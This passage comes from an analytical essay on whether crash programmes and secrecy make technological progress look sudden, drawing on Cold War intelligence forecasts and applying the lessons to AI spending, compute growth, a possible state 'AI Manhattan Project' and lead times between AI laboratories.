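Skill depends partly on money, because training uses fuel, ammunition and time. Biddle's argument also concerns conventional land war, where soldiers can survive shelling by spreading out. That defence doesn't protect a city from a nuclear bomb. His case is therefore strongest for the gradual improvements that make up most military research, and weakest for nuclear weapons, the jump that prompted the debate.

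In 2023 Biddle wrote that new technology had not revolutionised the war in Ukraine, and that tank losses there resembled those of the world wars. Drones have become far more numerous since then, so his argument needs retesting, but the front has still moved slowly. Soldiers on both sides now hide in groups of two or three, a more extreme form of the dispersion that Dupuy traced back to the seventeenth century. In 2025 Russia outspent Ukraine by more than two to one but captured less than 1% of Ukrainian territory.

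## How secrecy makes steady progress look sudden

Comparisons between countries depend on weapons that outsiders can see. Governments hide many of their most important projects, so when one becomes public, it can look like a leap even if its engineers improved the weapon a little every year.

Suppose the range of the best missile has been growing by 10% a year and has reached 1,000 kilometres. One government then starts a secret programme that raises the range by 40% a year, and publishes nothing until the fifth year.

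| Year | Actual range (km) | Range on the old trend (km) | Years ahead of the old trend | What outsiders learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 km |
| 1 | 1,400 | 1,100 | 2.5 | Nothing |
| 2 | 1,960 | 1,210 | 5.1 | Nothing |
| 3 | 2,744 | 1,331 | 7.6 | Nothing |
| 4 | 3,842 | 1,464 | 10.1 | Nothing |
| 5 | 5,378 | 1,611 | 12.7 | 5,378 km |

An outside forecaster who sees only the first and last rows records a single discontinuity of nearly 13 years. The engineers saw five steps of two and a half years each, all well below AI Impacts' ten-year minimum for a discontinuity. The programme really is 13 years ahead of the old trend, but the gain looks sudden only because the steps in between were secret.

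The forecaster may also mistake the new missile for a lucky breakthrough and expect growth to return to 10% a year. The forecast for the sixth year would then be a range of about 5,900 kilometres, but the programme will reach about 7,500.

Crash programmes are usually more secret than ordinary weapons research, so secrecy could explain part of any link between concentrated spending and sudden jumps. It can't explain very large jumps, because it hides progress without adding any. The scientists at Los Alamos knew almost everything about the atomic bomb, and they too saw explosive power per unit of weight increase thousands of times over in one test. Secrecy made this real jump more of a shock to everyone else.

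The Hoover Institution's *Strategic Surprise* (2026) counts a new capability as a strategic surprise if decision makers do not expect it and it alters the balance of power. By that definition, a weapon can be a surprise even if its technology is old.

### Forecasts of the Soviet bomb

The first Soviet atomic test, on 29 August 1949, was a surprise of this kind. The Americans had tested a similar bomb four years earlier and had been trying ever since to guess when the Soviet Union would follow.

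The historian of science Michael Gordin collects many of the guesses in *How Long Until Armageddon?* General Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, spoke of 7 to 10 years in September 1945 and of 15 to 20 two months later. Szilard said six. The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz estimated in 1946 that it would take five more years. Senator Arthur Vandenberg guessed two years in December 1945, but soon moved to five.

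Gordin notes that people with more secret information tended to predict later dates for the first Soviet atomic bomb, and were further from the truth. Groves knew that an Anglo-American trust controlled 97% of the world's known uranium, and he thought the ruined Soviet economy could not build a nuclear industry. The uranium shortage did slow the Soviet project, but Groves had not allowed for how much Stalin would make the population sacrifice. These few guesses can't establish a general rule about secret information, but they do show that people can go wrong by giving it too much weight, even when it is true.

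The newly founded CIA did no better. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury 2005) traces its estimates through declassified records. In October 1946, analysts at the CIA's forerunner expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948, they thought mid-1953 was the most probable date and mid-1950 the earliest. They expected to wait five years, but the bomb came in 14 months. They repeated the 1953 date five days before the test. According to Burr's *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*, they also repeated it after the test, three days before President Truman announced the explosion.

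The analysts had based their estimate on the pace of the American project. In June 1947 they thought the Soviets had at most a small experimental reactor, like the one in Chicago in December 1942. The Americans had taken 31 months to get from that reactor to a bomb, so the analysts put the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb at January 1950. This worst case was only five months too late. But they expected a lack of good uranium ore to delay the Soviets further, and they had some reason to think the work was going badly. Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* reproduces a 1948 memorandum reporting that the highest Soviet authority was "seriously disturbed by the lack of progress" in the summer of 1947.

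Soviet scientists had been working on the bomb since 1943, moving from experiments to reactors to a test. Outsiders who watched only for explosions saw no sign of this progress for four years, until the test.

### Missiles that were not there

In March 1957, the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities and Probable Programs in the Guided Missile Field* reported no direct evidence that the Soviet Union was developing an intercontinental missile, and estimated that one could be ready for use in 1960 or 1961. The R-7, a Soviet intercontinental missile, flew that August. The report also estimated that the Soviets could put a satellite into orbit in 1957 and would probably try hard to be first. Sputnik, the first satellite, astonished the American public that October, but readers of the secret estimate had had seven months' warning.

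After Sputnik, the analysts overcorrected. In December 1957, the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* predicted that the Soviet Union would have up to ten operational missiles sometime between mid-1958 and mid-1959, and 500 two or three years after that. Politicians began to warn of a "missile gap", a period in which the Soviet Union would have far more long-range missiles than the United States.

The table shows how many Soviet launchers American agencies projected in an estimate approved in February 1960, and the true figures from *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975).

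| Date | Actual launchers | US Air Force's projection | Intelligence agencies' projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 185 | 140–200 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 385 | 250–350 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 640 | 350–450 |

The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake. In February 1959 he announced that his country was mass-producing intercontinental missiles, and in June CIA analysts accepted this as fact. But a panel of outside experts, which had expected 20 to 30 more test flights by July 1959, found that only 15 had taken place by August. The panel concluded that the programme was "deliberate" rather than a crash effort. This brought the estimates down, but they remained far too high.

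Nobody had found a launch site in the field. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) explains that analysts did not take the lack of firm evidence to mean there were no sites, because they could observe so little of the Soviet Union. That was reasonable in 1959, but by September 1961 they had good coverage of more than half of the likeliest areas, according to the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961). At eight launchers to a site, 140 to 200 launchers would have filled about 18 to 25 sites, and with that coverage the analysts should have found at least nine. They had confirmed three, all unfinished, and suspected two more.

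American analysts cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. Soviet leaders had apparently decided around 1958 to build only a few of the cumbersome R-7s and wait for a smaller missile. To an outsider following the American estimates, a huge force would have seemed to appear and then vanish, while the real number of launchers stayed at four. The new estimate also predicted 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963, and the true figure was 91.

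American defence secretaries rarely overestimated future Soviet forces in their long-range forecasts from 1962 to 1971, although the missile gap had convinced many people that the United States always exaggerated them. In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), Albert Wohlstetter, a nuclear strategist who had worked at RAND, checked 51 of these forecasts, each of which gave a low and a high figure for Soviet missiles or bombers. He found that the low figure never exceeded the true number, the midpoint exceeded it twice, and the high figure exceeded it nine times. The number of intercontinental missiles grew, on average, three times as much as the midpoint forecasts implied.

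Wohlstetter blamed a reaction against the earlier mistake and an assumption that the Soviets would be content with enough missiles to destroy a few cities. He also pointed out that even during the missile gap, the Americans had greatly underestimated shorter-range missiles aimed at Europe, by about as much as they had overestimated the intercontinental ones.

Wohlstetter's 51 cases provide less evidence than 51 independent cases would, because they all concern four kinds of weapon during one long build-up. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy*, he also had a political purpose, which was to undermine both President Nixon's arms agreement and the improvement in relations with Moscow. His figures still refute the claim that American forecasts were always too high.

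He left out forecasts that depended mainly on launchers already under construction. Those forecasts were only about 3% too low for intercontinental missiles and 2% too high for submarine missiles. Once satellites could photograph building sites, secrecy was no longer the main problem. The remaining errors were about what Soviet leaders would decide to build next, which the leaders themselves may sometimes not have known.

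Forecasters can be wrong even about their own side's technology. Wohlstetter recalls in *Rivals, But No "Race"*, the second part of his review, that American planners in the mid-1950s expected their first intercontinental missiles to miss by three to five nautical miles. The missiles turned out to be more accurate.

Fear had returned by the late 1970s, when supporters of new American missiles warned that from the early 1980s the Soviets might be able to destroy most American missiles in their silos. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) argues that even if the Soviets had this advantage in theory, the result of such an attack would have been too uncertain for their leaders to exploit it.

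### Eleven years of hidden stealth

A stealth aircraft's shape and coating reflect very little of a radar signal back to its source. Air & Space Forces Magazine dates the idea for the American F-117 to 1975. A smaller test aircraft, Have Blue, first flew on 1 December 1977, according to Ponder's *December 1st is an historic day for “stealth” fighters*. The air force approved the full-size aircraft a year later, and it flew in June 1981 and entered service in 1983. The Pentagon did not admit it existed until November 1988, and the public got a close look only in the spring of 1990, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Black Jet* (1990) recounts.

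The programme progressed through models, test flights and production aircraft, but most people outside it learned of the aircraft only after it had been in service for five years. To them, a combat aircraft that radar could barely detect seemed to arrive all at once.

The F-117 was never completely secret. In 1980 the defence secretary, Harold Brown, announced that the United States could build aircraft that radar would struggle to detect. Press speculation peaked when one crashed near Bakersfield, California, in July 1986. That year a toy company released a plastic kit of an imagined "F-19 Stealth Fighter", which became the best-selling model kit of all time, according to The National Interest's *F-117 Nighthawk*. Outsiders had guessed that the aircraft existed but had its design wrong. The kit had smooth curves, while the real aircraft was all flat panels.

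The years of steady work don't rule out a real jump early on. The shape Lockheed's engineers developed in the mid-1970s may have reflected far less radar energy than any earlier aircraft, but nobody has published enough measurements over time to compare it with the earlier trend. Late disclosure can also make a real jump look smaller. A historian who dates the F-117 to 1988 instead of 1983 will understate the jump by five years of progress.

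### What a secret project gives away

A big project needs money, buildings, materials and people, any of which can reveal its existence. In 1943 a Senate committee under Harry Truman, the future president, began asking about large, unexplained spending in Washington State, where the Manhattan Project was building its plutonium works. The secretary of war asked Truman to stop, and he did, without learning what the project was.

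Construction is harder to hide from the air. The Soviet missile sites of 1961 had their own railway lines and took about two years to build, so photographs could reveal them well before they were ready. But observers often can't tell what a building is for. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* quotes a report of a rumoured nuclear plant at Chirchik in Soviet Central Asia, more than two miles long and surrounded by a thirty-foot electrified fence. The fence showed that the site was important but revealed little else about it. A July 1949 estimate in the National Security Archive describes a completed Soviet plant that looked suited to extracting plutonium. The estimate treats this as a sign that a bomb might come by mid-1950, but notes that the Soviets could have built the plant before they had anything to put in it.

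Rare materials gave the best clue to the Soviet bomb. From late 1946, informants at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that it was making very pure calcium, which is used to produce uranium metal. Steury puts the shipments at 30 tons a month, roughly a hundred times the rate of production in the whole United States, which made three to five tons a year. Each month's shipments were enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal. One informant supplied papers for three railway wagons bound for a uranium plant near Moscow.

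CIA analysts saw these reports and calculated that the calcium implied two large reactors. They set the calculation aside because pre-war geological surveys indicated that the Soviet Union did not have enough uranium ore to run the reactors. The surveys looked more scientific but were weaker evidence, and Soviet miners were in fact working poorer ores that the analysts had underrated.

Recruitment had provided similar evidence. The Soviets took dozens of German nuclear specialists east in 1945. One physicist, Adolf Krebs, went to a job interview at the uranium plant, heard about its new production process, and was allowed to go home. He promptly crossed into West Berlin and told Western intelligence what he had heard. The analysts later located other specialists from the postmarks and shared box numbers on their letters home.

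A lack of publications can also reveal a secret project. From 1939 Szilard pressed fellow physicists to stop publishing work on fission, and by the early 1940s most American and British results had disappeared from the journals. Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist serving as an army lieutenant, noticed in 1942 that foreign journals no longer carried articles on nuclear topics. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project.

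Flyorov's letter was only one of the reasons Stalin acted. According to an archive summary of a later letter by Kurchatov, the Soviet project's scientific director, the small programme that began in the winter of 1942–43 resulted from both spies' reports and pressure from scientists. Flyorov's reasoning also worked only because physicists had published so freely before, since silence from a laboratory that has never published is not a clue.

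### Size, spies and lead time

Larger projects should be harder to hide, if only because more people know about them. If each person has a one in 100,000 chance of giving the secret away in a given year, a project with 5,000 people has a 5% chance of a leak that year. With 125,000 people, about as many as the Manhattan Project employed at its peak, the chance is 71%. The one in 100,000 figure is invented, and managers can lower the risk by telling most workers very little, as at Oak Ridge, where few people knew that they were making material for a bomb.

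The historical cases suggest that a large project's existence is harder to hide than its progress. American analysts knew that the Soviet Union had a bomb programme, where some of its scientists lived and what it was buying, but they still misjudged by four years when it would have a bomb. How well a project is hidden also depends on who is looking. The Manhattan Project stayed secret from Germany and from most Americans, but at least three spies at Los Alamos passed information to Moscow. Small projects may leave almost no evidence. Before the British told anyone about the cavity magnetron, a spy would have had to investigate two physicists in a Birmingham laboratory to find it.

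Concealment can lengthen a country's lead, because a rival who doesn't know that a weapon is possible has little reason to start work on it. Espionage shortens that lead. If stolen documents saved the Soviet atomic bomb project one to two years, as historians often estimate, the American lead would have been five or six years without them, rather than four. As late as July 1950, six months after the physicist Klaus Fuchs confessed to spying at Los Alamos, CIA analysts held that the Soviets had gained nothing from it.

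A government also has to plan around the lead it thinks it has. American officials expected a Soviet bomb in mid-1953, so they were counting on a monopoly of about eight years, twice as long as it lasted. They would have kept believing in it after the Soviet test in August 1949 if their aircraft had not picked up radioactive debris. Truman's announcement of the explosion on 23 September shocked Soviet leaders, who had no idea the Americans could detect it, according to History News Network.

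According to Gordin, the Soviets hinted before the test that they already had the bomb, to discourage an American attack. Once they had one, they kept quiet because an announcement might have provoked an attack before they could build more. Khrushchev, by contrast, boasted of a missile force he did not have. Both a rival's claims and its silence are therefore poor evidence of its progress.

Concentrating a project may expose it more to espionage. When one laboratory holds most of a country's knowledge of a weapon, a single well-placed spy can steal years of work, as Klaus Fuchs did. Stolen knowledge helps less if the hard part is manufacturing, as China found when it tried to match the F-22.

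## What this implies for judging the pace of AI

AI spending is much less secret than weapons spending because the largest spenders are publicly traded companies that report their spending every quarter. In 2026 they were spending far more than the Manhattan Project did, even relative to the size of the economy, but no single project got most of the money.

### Who pays

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up their plans for the full year to between $720 and $740 billion. US GDP was about $33 trillion, according to Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), so the four companies' planned spending was about 2.2% of GDP, compared with 0.4% for the Manhattan Project at its peak.

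Not all of this money goes to AI. Amazon's cloud computing division, for example, accounted for only about two-thirds of the company's total that quarter. But many other companies also invest in AI. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, expected worldwide capital spending on AI to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, about 3% of American GDP (*Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, 2026). The whole American defence budget for 2027 is 3.22% of GDP, by the figures in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*.

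The table compares several spenders with the Manhattan Project's peak year. The American shares use the $33 trillion figure, and the Chinese share uses China's 2020 GDP of about $15 trillion.

| Spender | Yearly amount | Share of GDP | Compared with the Manhattan Project's peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four largest companies, 2026 | $720–740 billion | 2.2% | 5.5 times |
| OpenAI, on computing, 2026 | $50 billion | 0.15% | Two-fifths |
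| Pentagon request for AI and autonomy, 2026 | $13.4 billion | 0.04% | A tenth |
| Pentagon request for AI data centres, 2027 | $29.5 billion | 0.09% | A fifth |
| Pentagon request for its drone and autonomy group, 2027 | $54.6 billion | 0.17% | Two-fifths |
| Chinese military, AI, older minimum estimate | $1.6 billion | 0.01% | A fortieth |

The row for OpenAI is the closest match to the Manhattan Project because it covers one organisation pursuing one goal. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. As a share of the economy, that is still less than half of what the Manhattan Project had.

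American military spending on AI is hard to total because officials often combine it with spending on drones. The 2026 request included $9.4 billion for aerial drones (CDO Magazine, *Pentagon Seeks $13.4 bn for AI and Autonomy FY 2026 Budget Request*, 2025). For 2027, the Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion for its Defense Autonomous Working Group, up from $225.9 million (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask*, 2026). The Pentagon also wants $29.5 billion for secure data centres and AI supercomputers (DefenseScoop, *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*).

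Congress may not provide anything like these sums. Only $1 billion of the drone group's money was in the Pentagon's base budget, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). The Senate's bill would add $3 billion to that, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary, *Defense, 2027*. Even if Congress approved both requests in full, they would total only 0.25% of GDP.

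The Chinese figure is much less certain. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated some years ago that China's military spent at least $1.6 billion a year on AI. According to the South China Morning Post, the researchers worked from more than 18,300 published contracts and thought China might be spending as much as the American military or more. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024. These requests show what the military wants to buy, but they would not include secret purchases.

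Outsiders do not agree on China's total military budget. CSIS's *What Does China Really Spend on its Military?* gives the official figure for 2025 as about $246.5 billion and two independent estimates as $335.5 billion and $341 billion. The gap between the official figure and the independent estimates is many times larger than any public estimate of Chinese military AI spending. But China would have to spend roughly $80 billion a year on military AI to match the Manhattan Project's share of GDP, about a quarter of its military budget by the independent estimates. No public evidence points to a programme of that size. Chinese civilian investment is also growing more slowly than American investment. The economics newsletter Apricitas reports that Chinese investment in software and information technology rose by about 20% in a year, from a much lower base than in the US.

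In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) considered it plausible that private spending on advanced AI exceeded the military research budget of nearly every country. The exception they had in mind was presumably the United States, which spent about $140 billion on military research, development and testing in 2025. The Senate bill would raise that to $203 billion in 2027, less than the four companies spent in a single quarter of 2026. This comparison overstates the companies' research spending, because most of their money buys chips and buildings, many of which serve paying customers. OpenAI benefits if governments regard its industry as strategically important. Still, companies rather than armed forces now fund most AI progress, so military budgets are a poor guide to its pace.

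AI spending is also less concentrated than its size suggests. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. The five best-equipped laboratories, at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google and Meta, probably used less than half between them. The remaining chips ran smaller companies' models, advertising systems and other applications.

### What pooling would add

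Suppose a government combined these resources in one project. How far ahead it would get depends on how fast AI companies were already adding compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts that growth at fivefold a year for leading language models since 2020. If compute normally grows g-fold each year and a project multiplies it by k in one step, then:

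size in years = ln(k) ÷ ln(g)

A tenfold increase therefore equals about 1.4 years of normal growth, or 1.5 years if growth is 4.5-fold a year, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate for AI models of all kinds since 2010. The right-hand column below uses a slower rate of 2.5-fold a year, which is how fast the computing power of newly sold AI chips has been growing.

| One-time increase in compute | Years ahead if compute grows fivefold a year | Years ahead if it grows 2.5-fold a year |
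|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 4.5 times | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| 10 times | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| 100 times | 2.9 | 5.0 |

To reach AI Impacts' ten-year minimum for a discontinuity, a project would need about 9,500 times the usual compute at the slower rate and nearly ten million times at the faster one, and no government could buy that much in either case.

Rising spending already accounts for most of the growth in training compute. By Epoch AI's figures, the cost of training leading models rises 3.5-fold a year and chips' performance per dollar rises 1.49-fold, so compute grows about 5.2-fold a year. If companies stopped increasing their training budgets, compute would grow only 1.49-fold a year, and a tenfold increase by a government would equal nearly six years of growth instead of 1.4. A state project would therefore look most impressive after a slump in private investment, which is possible.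 Fitzgerald calculates that the four companies' combined free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, fell by 70% in a year, though he still expects them to spend about $1 trillion in 2027.

*How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), also from Epoch AI, gives the most detailed estimate of what a state project could do. It assumes the American government would take over private computing resources and spend up to $244 billion a year, or 0.8% of GDP, the Apollo programme's peak share. After three years, the project could train a model with about 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, around two years ahead of schedule. Pooling private computing resources without extra money would multiply the largest project's compute by four or five and gain about a year, which agrees with the formula.

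They also checked whether there would be enough electricity. The project would need the equivalent of 27 million Nvidia H100 chips, which would draw about 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. They concluded that power stations already planned for 2027 could supply this if the government used its emergency powers to give the project priority.

The four companies now plan to spend three times that scenario's $244 billion budget in 2026. A project with the Manhattan Project's share of GDP would get about $132 billion a year, less than Google alone spends. If the government added this to a world total of $1 trillion, and could buy chips at the same price, spending would rise by 13%. By the formula, that would gain about four weeks. If the government instead gave all the money to OpenAI on top of the company's own $50 billion, OpenAI would have 3.6 times as much to spend and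 could get nearly ten months ahead.

Pooling the laboratories' chips would therefore matter more than new money. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 the five laboratories had the equivalent of about six million H100s, of which OpenAI had 1.7 million. Combining them would have given one project about 3.5 times OpenAI's compute, a lead of about nine months. But most of those chips were not free for training, because laboratories also use them to run models for customers. The government would have to shut down popular products or accept a smaller gain.

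The lead would probably shrink, too. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's stock of AI chips tripled, so OpenAI was taking a growing share. A project that already controlled nearly all the chips could grow only as fast as manufacturers made new ones. If it started 4.5 times above a trend of fivefold annual growth and then grew threefold a year, the old trend would catch up in about three years. The old trend could not continue for long either. In an example from Epoch AI, two laboratories that start with a fifth of the world's compute and grow a third faster than everyone else would have about 80% within five years.

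A year's more compute does not guarantee a year's more capability. Berg and Ho point out that engineers need test runs before they can train a much larger model, and these take time however much money is available. A war over Taiwan, where most advanced chips come from, might prompt a concentrated AI project but also cut off its supply of chips. A better training method might matter more than any of these factors, and pooling money under one management could reduce the variety of methods researchers try.

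### Proposals for a state project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for such a project in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He argued that AI would become an "utterly decisive military technology" and that China would start a formidable effort. He expected officials to begin asking around 2026 or 2027 whether the United States needed a Manhattan Project for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all human mental work. He thought that start-ups could not protect such a technology from foreign spies or be trusted to command it, and that a comfortable lead would allow time to make it safe.

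In November 2024 a congressional commission on China made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI its top recommendation. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) focuses on security and states that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. If that is right, a single project with strong defences could lengthen the American lead. It would also put the most valuable secrets in one place, as Los Alamos did.

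One critical essay, *An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable*, points out that the American government did not take over electricity, aerospace or the internet in this way, though all were important technologies. A commenter replied that those industries had no single step that was both hard to carry out and easy to monitor. On this view, AI does have one, because training a leading model takes an enormous cluster of chips, much as making a bomb takes a plant to enrich uranium. The comparison is fair for the first country to train a given model but weaker for those that follow, because others can copy a finished model in seconds, while every new bomb needs more uranium or plutonium.

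Another objection is that rivals would react. Pruet and colleagues describe two countries, one of which is permanently behind in AI. The weaker country has little to gain from attacking its rival's data centres if AI's benefits arrive gradually, but an attack looks more attractive if they arrive abruptly and would give the leader a decisive advantage. A government that announced a race for such an advantage would encourage the weaker country to expect an abrupt gain, whether or not one was technically possible.

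The American programme that most resembles these proposals is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order in November 2025. The order compares the mission's urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. It directs the Department of Energy to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data, and to train AI models that help with research in fields such as fusion and materials. The order provides no money, so the mission depends on what Congress approves. The department's first package, in December 2025, was worth a little over $320 million and paid for shared data, scientific models and automated laboratories. The four big companies now spend that much about every three and a half hours. By these standards the mission is an ordinary research programme, since it uses AI to speed up science and has not merged the private laboratories or their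 chips.

### Which advances were jumps

The older history of AI contains a few steps ahead of the trend, mostly small. Chess programs had been gaining strength for decades when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, though the public took the win as a sudden breakthrough. AI Impacts looked for jumps in the programs' ratings between 1984 and 2018 and found none equal to ten or more years of progress at the earlier rate. The largest was equal to about four years. Ratings that rise steadily will eventually pass the human champion's, even without a large jump.

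AlexNet, a neural network from the University of Toronto, was more of a surprise. It won a 2012 competition in which programs had to identify objects in photographs. The winning error rate had been 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011, so a straight line predicted 23.4%. AlexNet achieved 15.3%:

size in years = (23.4 − 15.3) ÷ 2.4 ≈ 3.4 years

AlexNet's jump isn't robust, because two earlier results are too few to show whether the trend was straight. Pruet and colleagues recount that researchers in 2006 had struggled to train networks with more than two hidden layers, while AlexNet had eight. Its designers predicted that faster chips and more data would be enough to improve their results. AlexNet's later effects were larger than the jump itself. Investment and research in neural networks grew rapidly, so AlexNet looks like a modest step followed by a lasting change in the rate of progress.

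Go programs made a bigger step, about ten years by Christiano's reckoning, in a field that had attracted very little investment.

More recent measures show faster growth rather than isolated steps. METR, a group that tests AI models, measures how long a task, timed by how long a human expert needs, a model can complete half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps every four months since 2024. The best model in early 2025 could manage about an hour. Doubling every seven months would bring that to about 8 hours by December 2026, and doubling every four months would bring it to about 38. Models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which is consistent with that range.

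Because task length grows so fast, a ten-year jump is almost impossible on this measure. Ten years of progress at the seven-month rate is about 17 doublings, so a model would have to go straight from one-hour tasks to tasks of about 145,000 hours, or 70 years of full-time work. A leap from one-hour tasks to month-long ones would transform many jobs but would count as only a little over four years of progress. Someone who used AI Impacts' ten-year rule to decide whether AI was dangerous could therefore miss such a change.

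Epoch AI's capabilities index combines results from many tests into one scale. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Models without this ability have improved by only 6 points a year. By November 2026 the faster rate had added about 17 points more than the slower rate would have, or nearly three years of progress at the slower rate. Epoch AI describes the rise as linear, though a forecaster who compared only the first and last scores might record a three-year jump. Reasoning did bring an immediate gain on many difficult problems, as Pruet and colleagues note, so some individual tests show a real jump even though the combined index mainly shows faster growth.

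The most dramatic recent gains were on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like puzzles that test whether a model can work out the rules for itself. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all of the puzzles and the leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%.

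This was very fast progress, but the test can't show whether it was a jump. It had no scores from earlier years to form a trend, and its designers had deliberately chosen puzzles that models of the time could not do. Steady progress also follows an S-shaped curve when it is measured in percentages. If the odds of solving a puzzle rise by the same factor every month, a model that starts at 1% and reaches 70% after eight months would score about 4% after two months, 13% after four and 37% after six. About half of the gain would come in the last two months, even though the underlying ability improved at a constant rate.

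Test conditions also affect scores. The same GPT-6.2 Astra scored 30 points higher, at 100%, in a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. The difference came from the software around the model, without any new training. A forecaster who mixed results from the two setups would mistake this difference for a sudden advance in AI.

### Lead time and visibility

Leads in AI are far shorter than they were for the atomic bomb. Sebastian Raschka, a machine learning researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best model anyone could download, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best model that the public could use but not download. The American nuclear monopoly lasted about four years.

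At the current rate of growth, training compute grows by a factor of only 1.5 in three months. A pooled American project that gained nine months to a year would noticeably change the race, perhaps quadrupling the gap, but its lead would still be at most a quarter as long as the nuclear monopoly.

The lag depends on what one measures. In October 2026, Epoch AI put it at six to seven months for cybersecurity. General tests may make the followers look closer than they are, because developers know which tests customers watch and can train their models with those in mind. The longer cybersecurity figure is more relevant to a government worried about cyberattacks.

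Two countries with equally good models would still differ in power if one had ten times as many chips, because it could run ten times as many copies or let each copy work on a problem for longer. Pruet and colleagues suggest that governments should track how much useful AI output a country can produce and how quickly it could redirect its chips in an emergency. Rankings of the best models include neither measure. A government with close control of its companies would have an advantage on the second, even if it had fewer chips.

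Raschka's three-month figure also excludes models that laboratories have not released. In November 2026 the start-up Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about quantum computers, using a system that ran a non-public Anthropic model, according to The Quantum Insider. OpenAI had already shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after it fell short in safety tests, Reuters reported. The true lead of the best American laboratories is therefore longer than their public lead by however long they keep their best models private. Chinese laboratories are also further along than their public models show if they hold models back.

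A delay in releasing models makes steady progress look sudden only if the length of the delay changes. If every laboratory kept each new model private for six months, outsiders would see progress about 7 points behind on Epoch AI's index, but rising at the normal rate. If the laboratories instead released nothing for a year and then released everything at once, outsiders would see 14 points of progress in a day. Laboratories that delay risky models for safety reasons could produce this effect, and so could a government that made AI research secret and later disclosed it.

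Large data centres are hard to hide. Epoch AI finds that a one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, and it tracks the largest ones by name. The biggest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has chips equivalent to 1.5 million H100s, and the project that Berg and Ho imagined would need eighteen times as many. Foreign governments would almost certainly notice the construction, the power lines and the chips missing from the market. But, as with the Soviet plants of the 1940s, they would know that the project existed without knowing how well it was going. Pruet and colleagues warn that an important discovery made inside a small data centre might be impossible to detect from outside.

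### How far the bomb is a guide

AI resembles the atomic bomb in its cost, its dependence on a scarce material input, and governments' fear that a rival will get it first. But even weak AI models have been useful enough to sell, whereas the bomb was useless without a critical mass. More than a billion people now use AI models, and the income pays for the next ones. Many companies compete for that income, and a slightly better model usually attracts customers at once. Christiano expects gradual progress under these conditions, and most of the combined measures since 2020 are consistent with that.

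Nuclear physicists could calculate in advance how much energy fission would release. AI researchers can predict fairly well how a model's average error will fall as compute rises, but they have no comparable way to calculate at what point the model will be able to run a company or design a weapon.

People who expect abrupt change reply that a model's skill can improve smoothly and still cross a threshold in what it can do. Pruet and colleagues give the example of a military trap, a move that looks attractive until one thinks, say, ten steps ahead. A planner who can see only nine steps ahead falls into it every time, so a small gain in planning could produce a large shift in military power. Real opponents set traps of many depths, which would smooth out much of this effect. However, the laboratory that first crosses one threshold may soon cross many others, because skills such as mathematics,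 coding and writing have tended to improve together.

The most important possible threshold is AI that can do AI research. The bomb has no counterpart to this, since an atomic bomb cannot help to design a better one. Suppose that AI does part of the work of research in almost no time and people do the rest at their usual speed. Then:

pace of research = normal pace ÷ share of the work that still needs people

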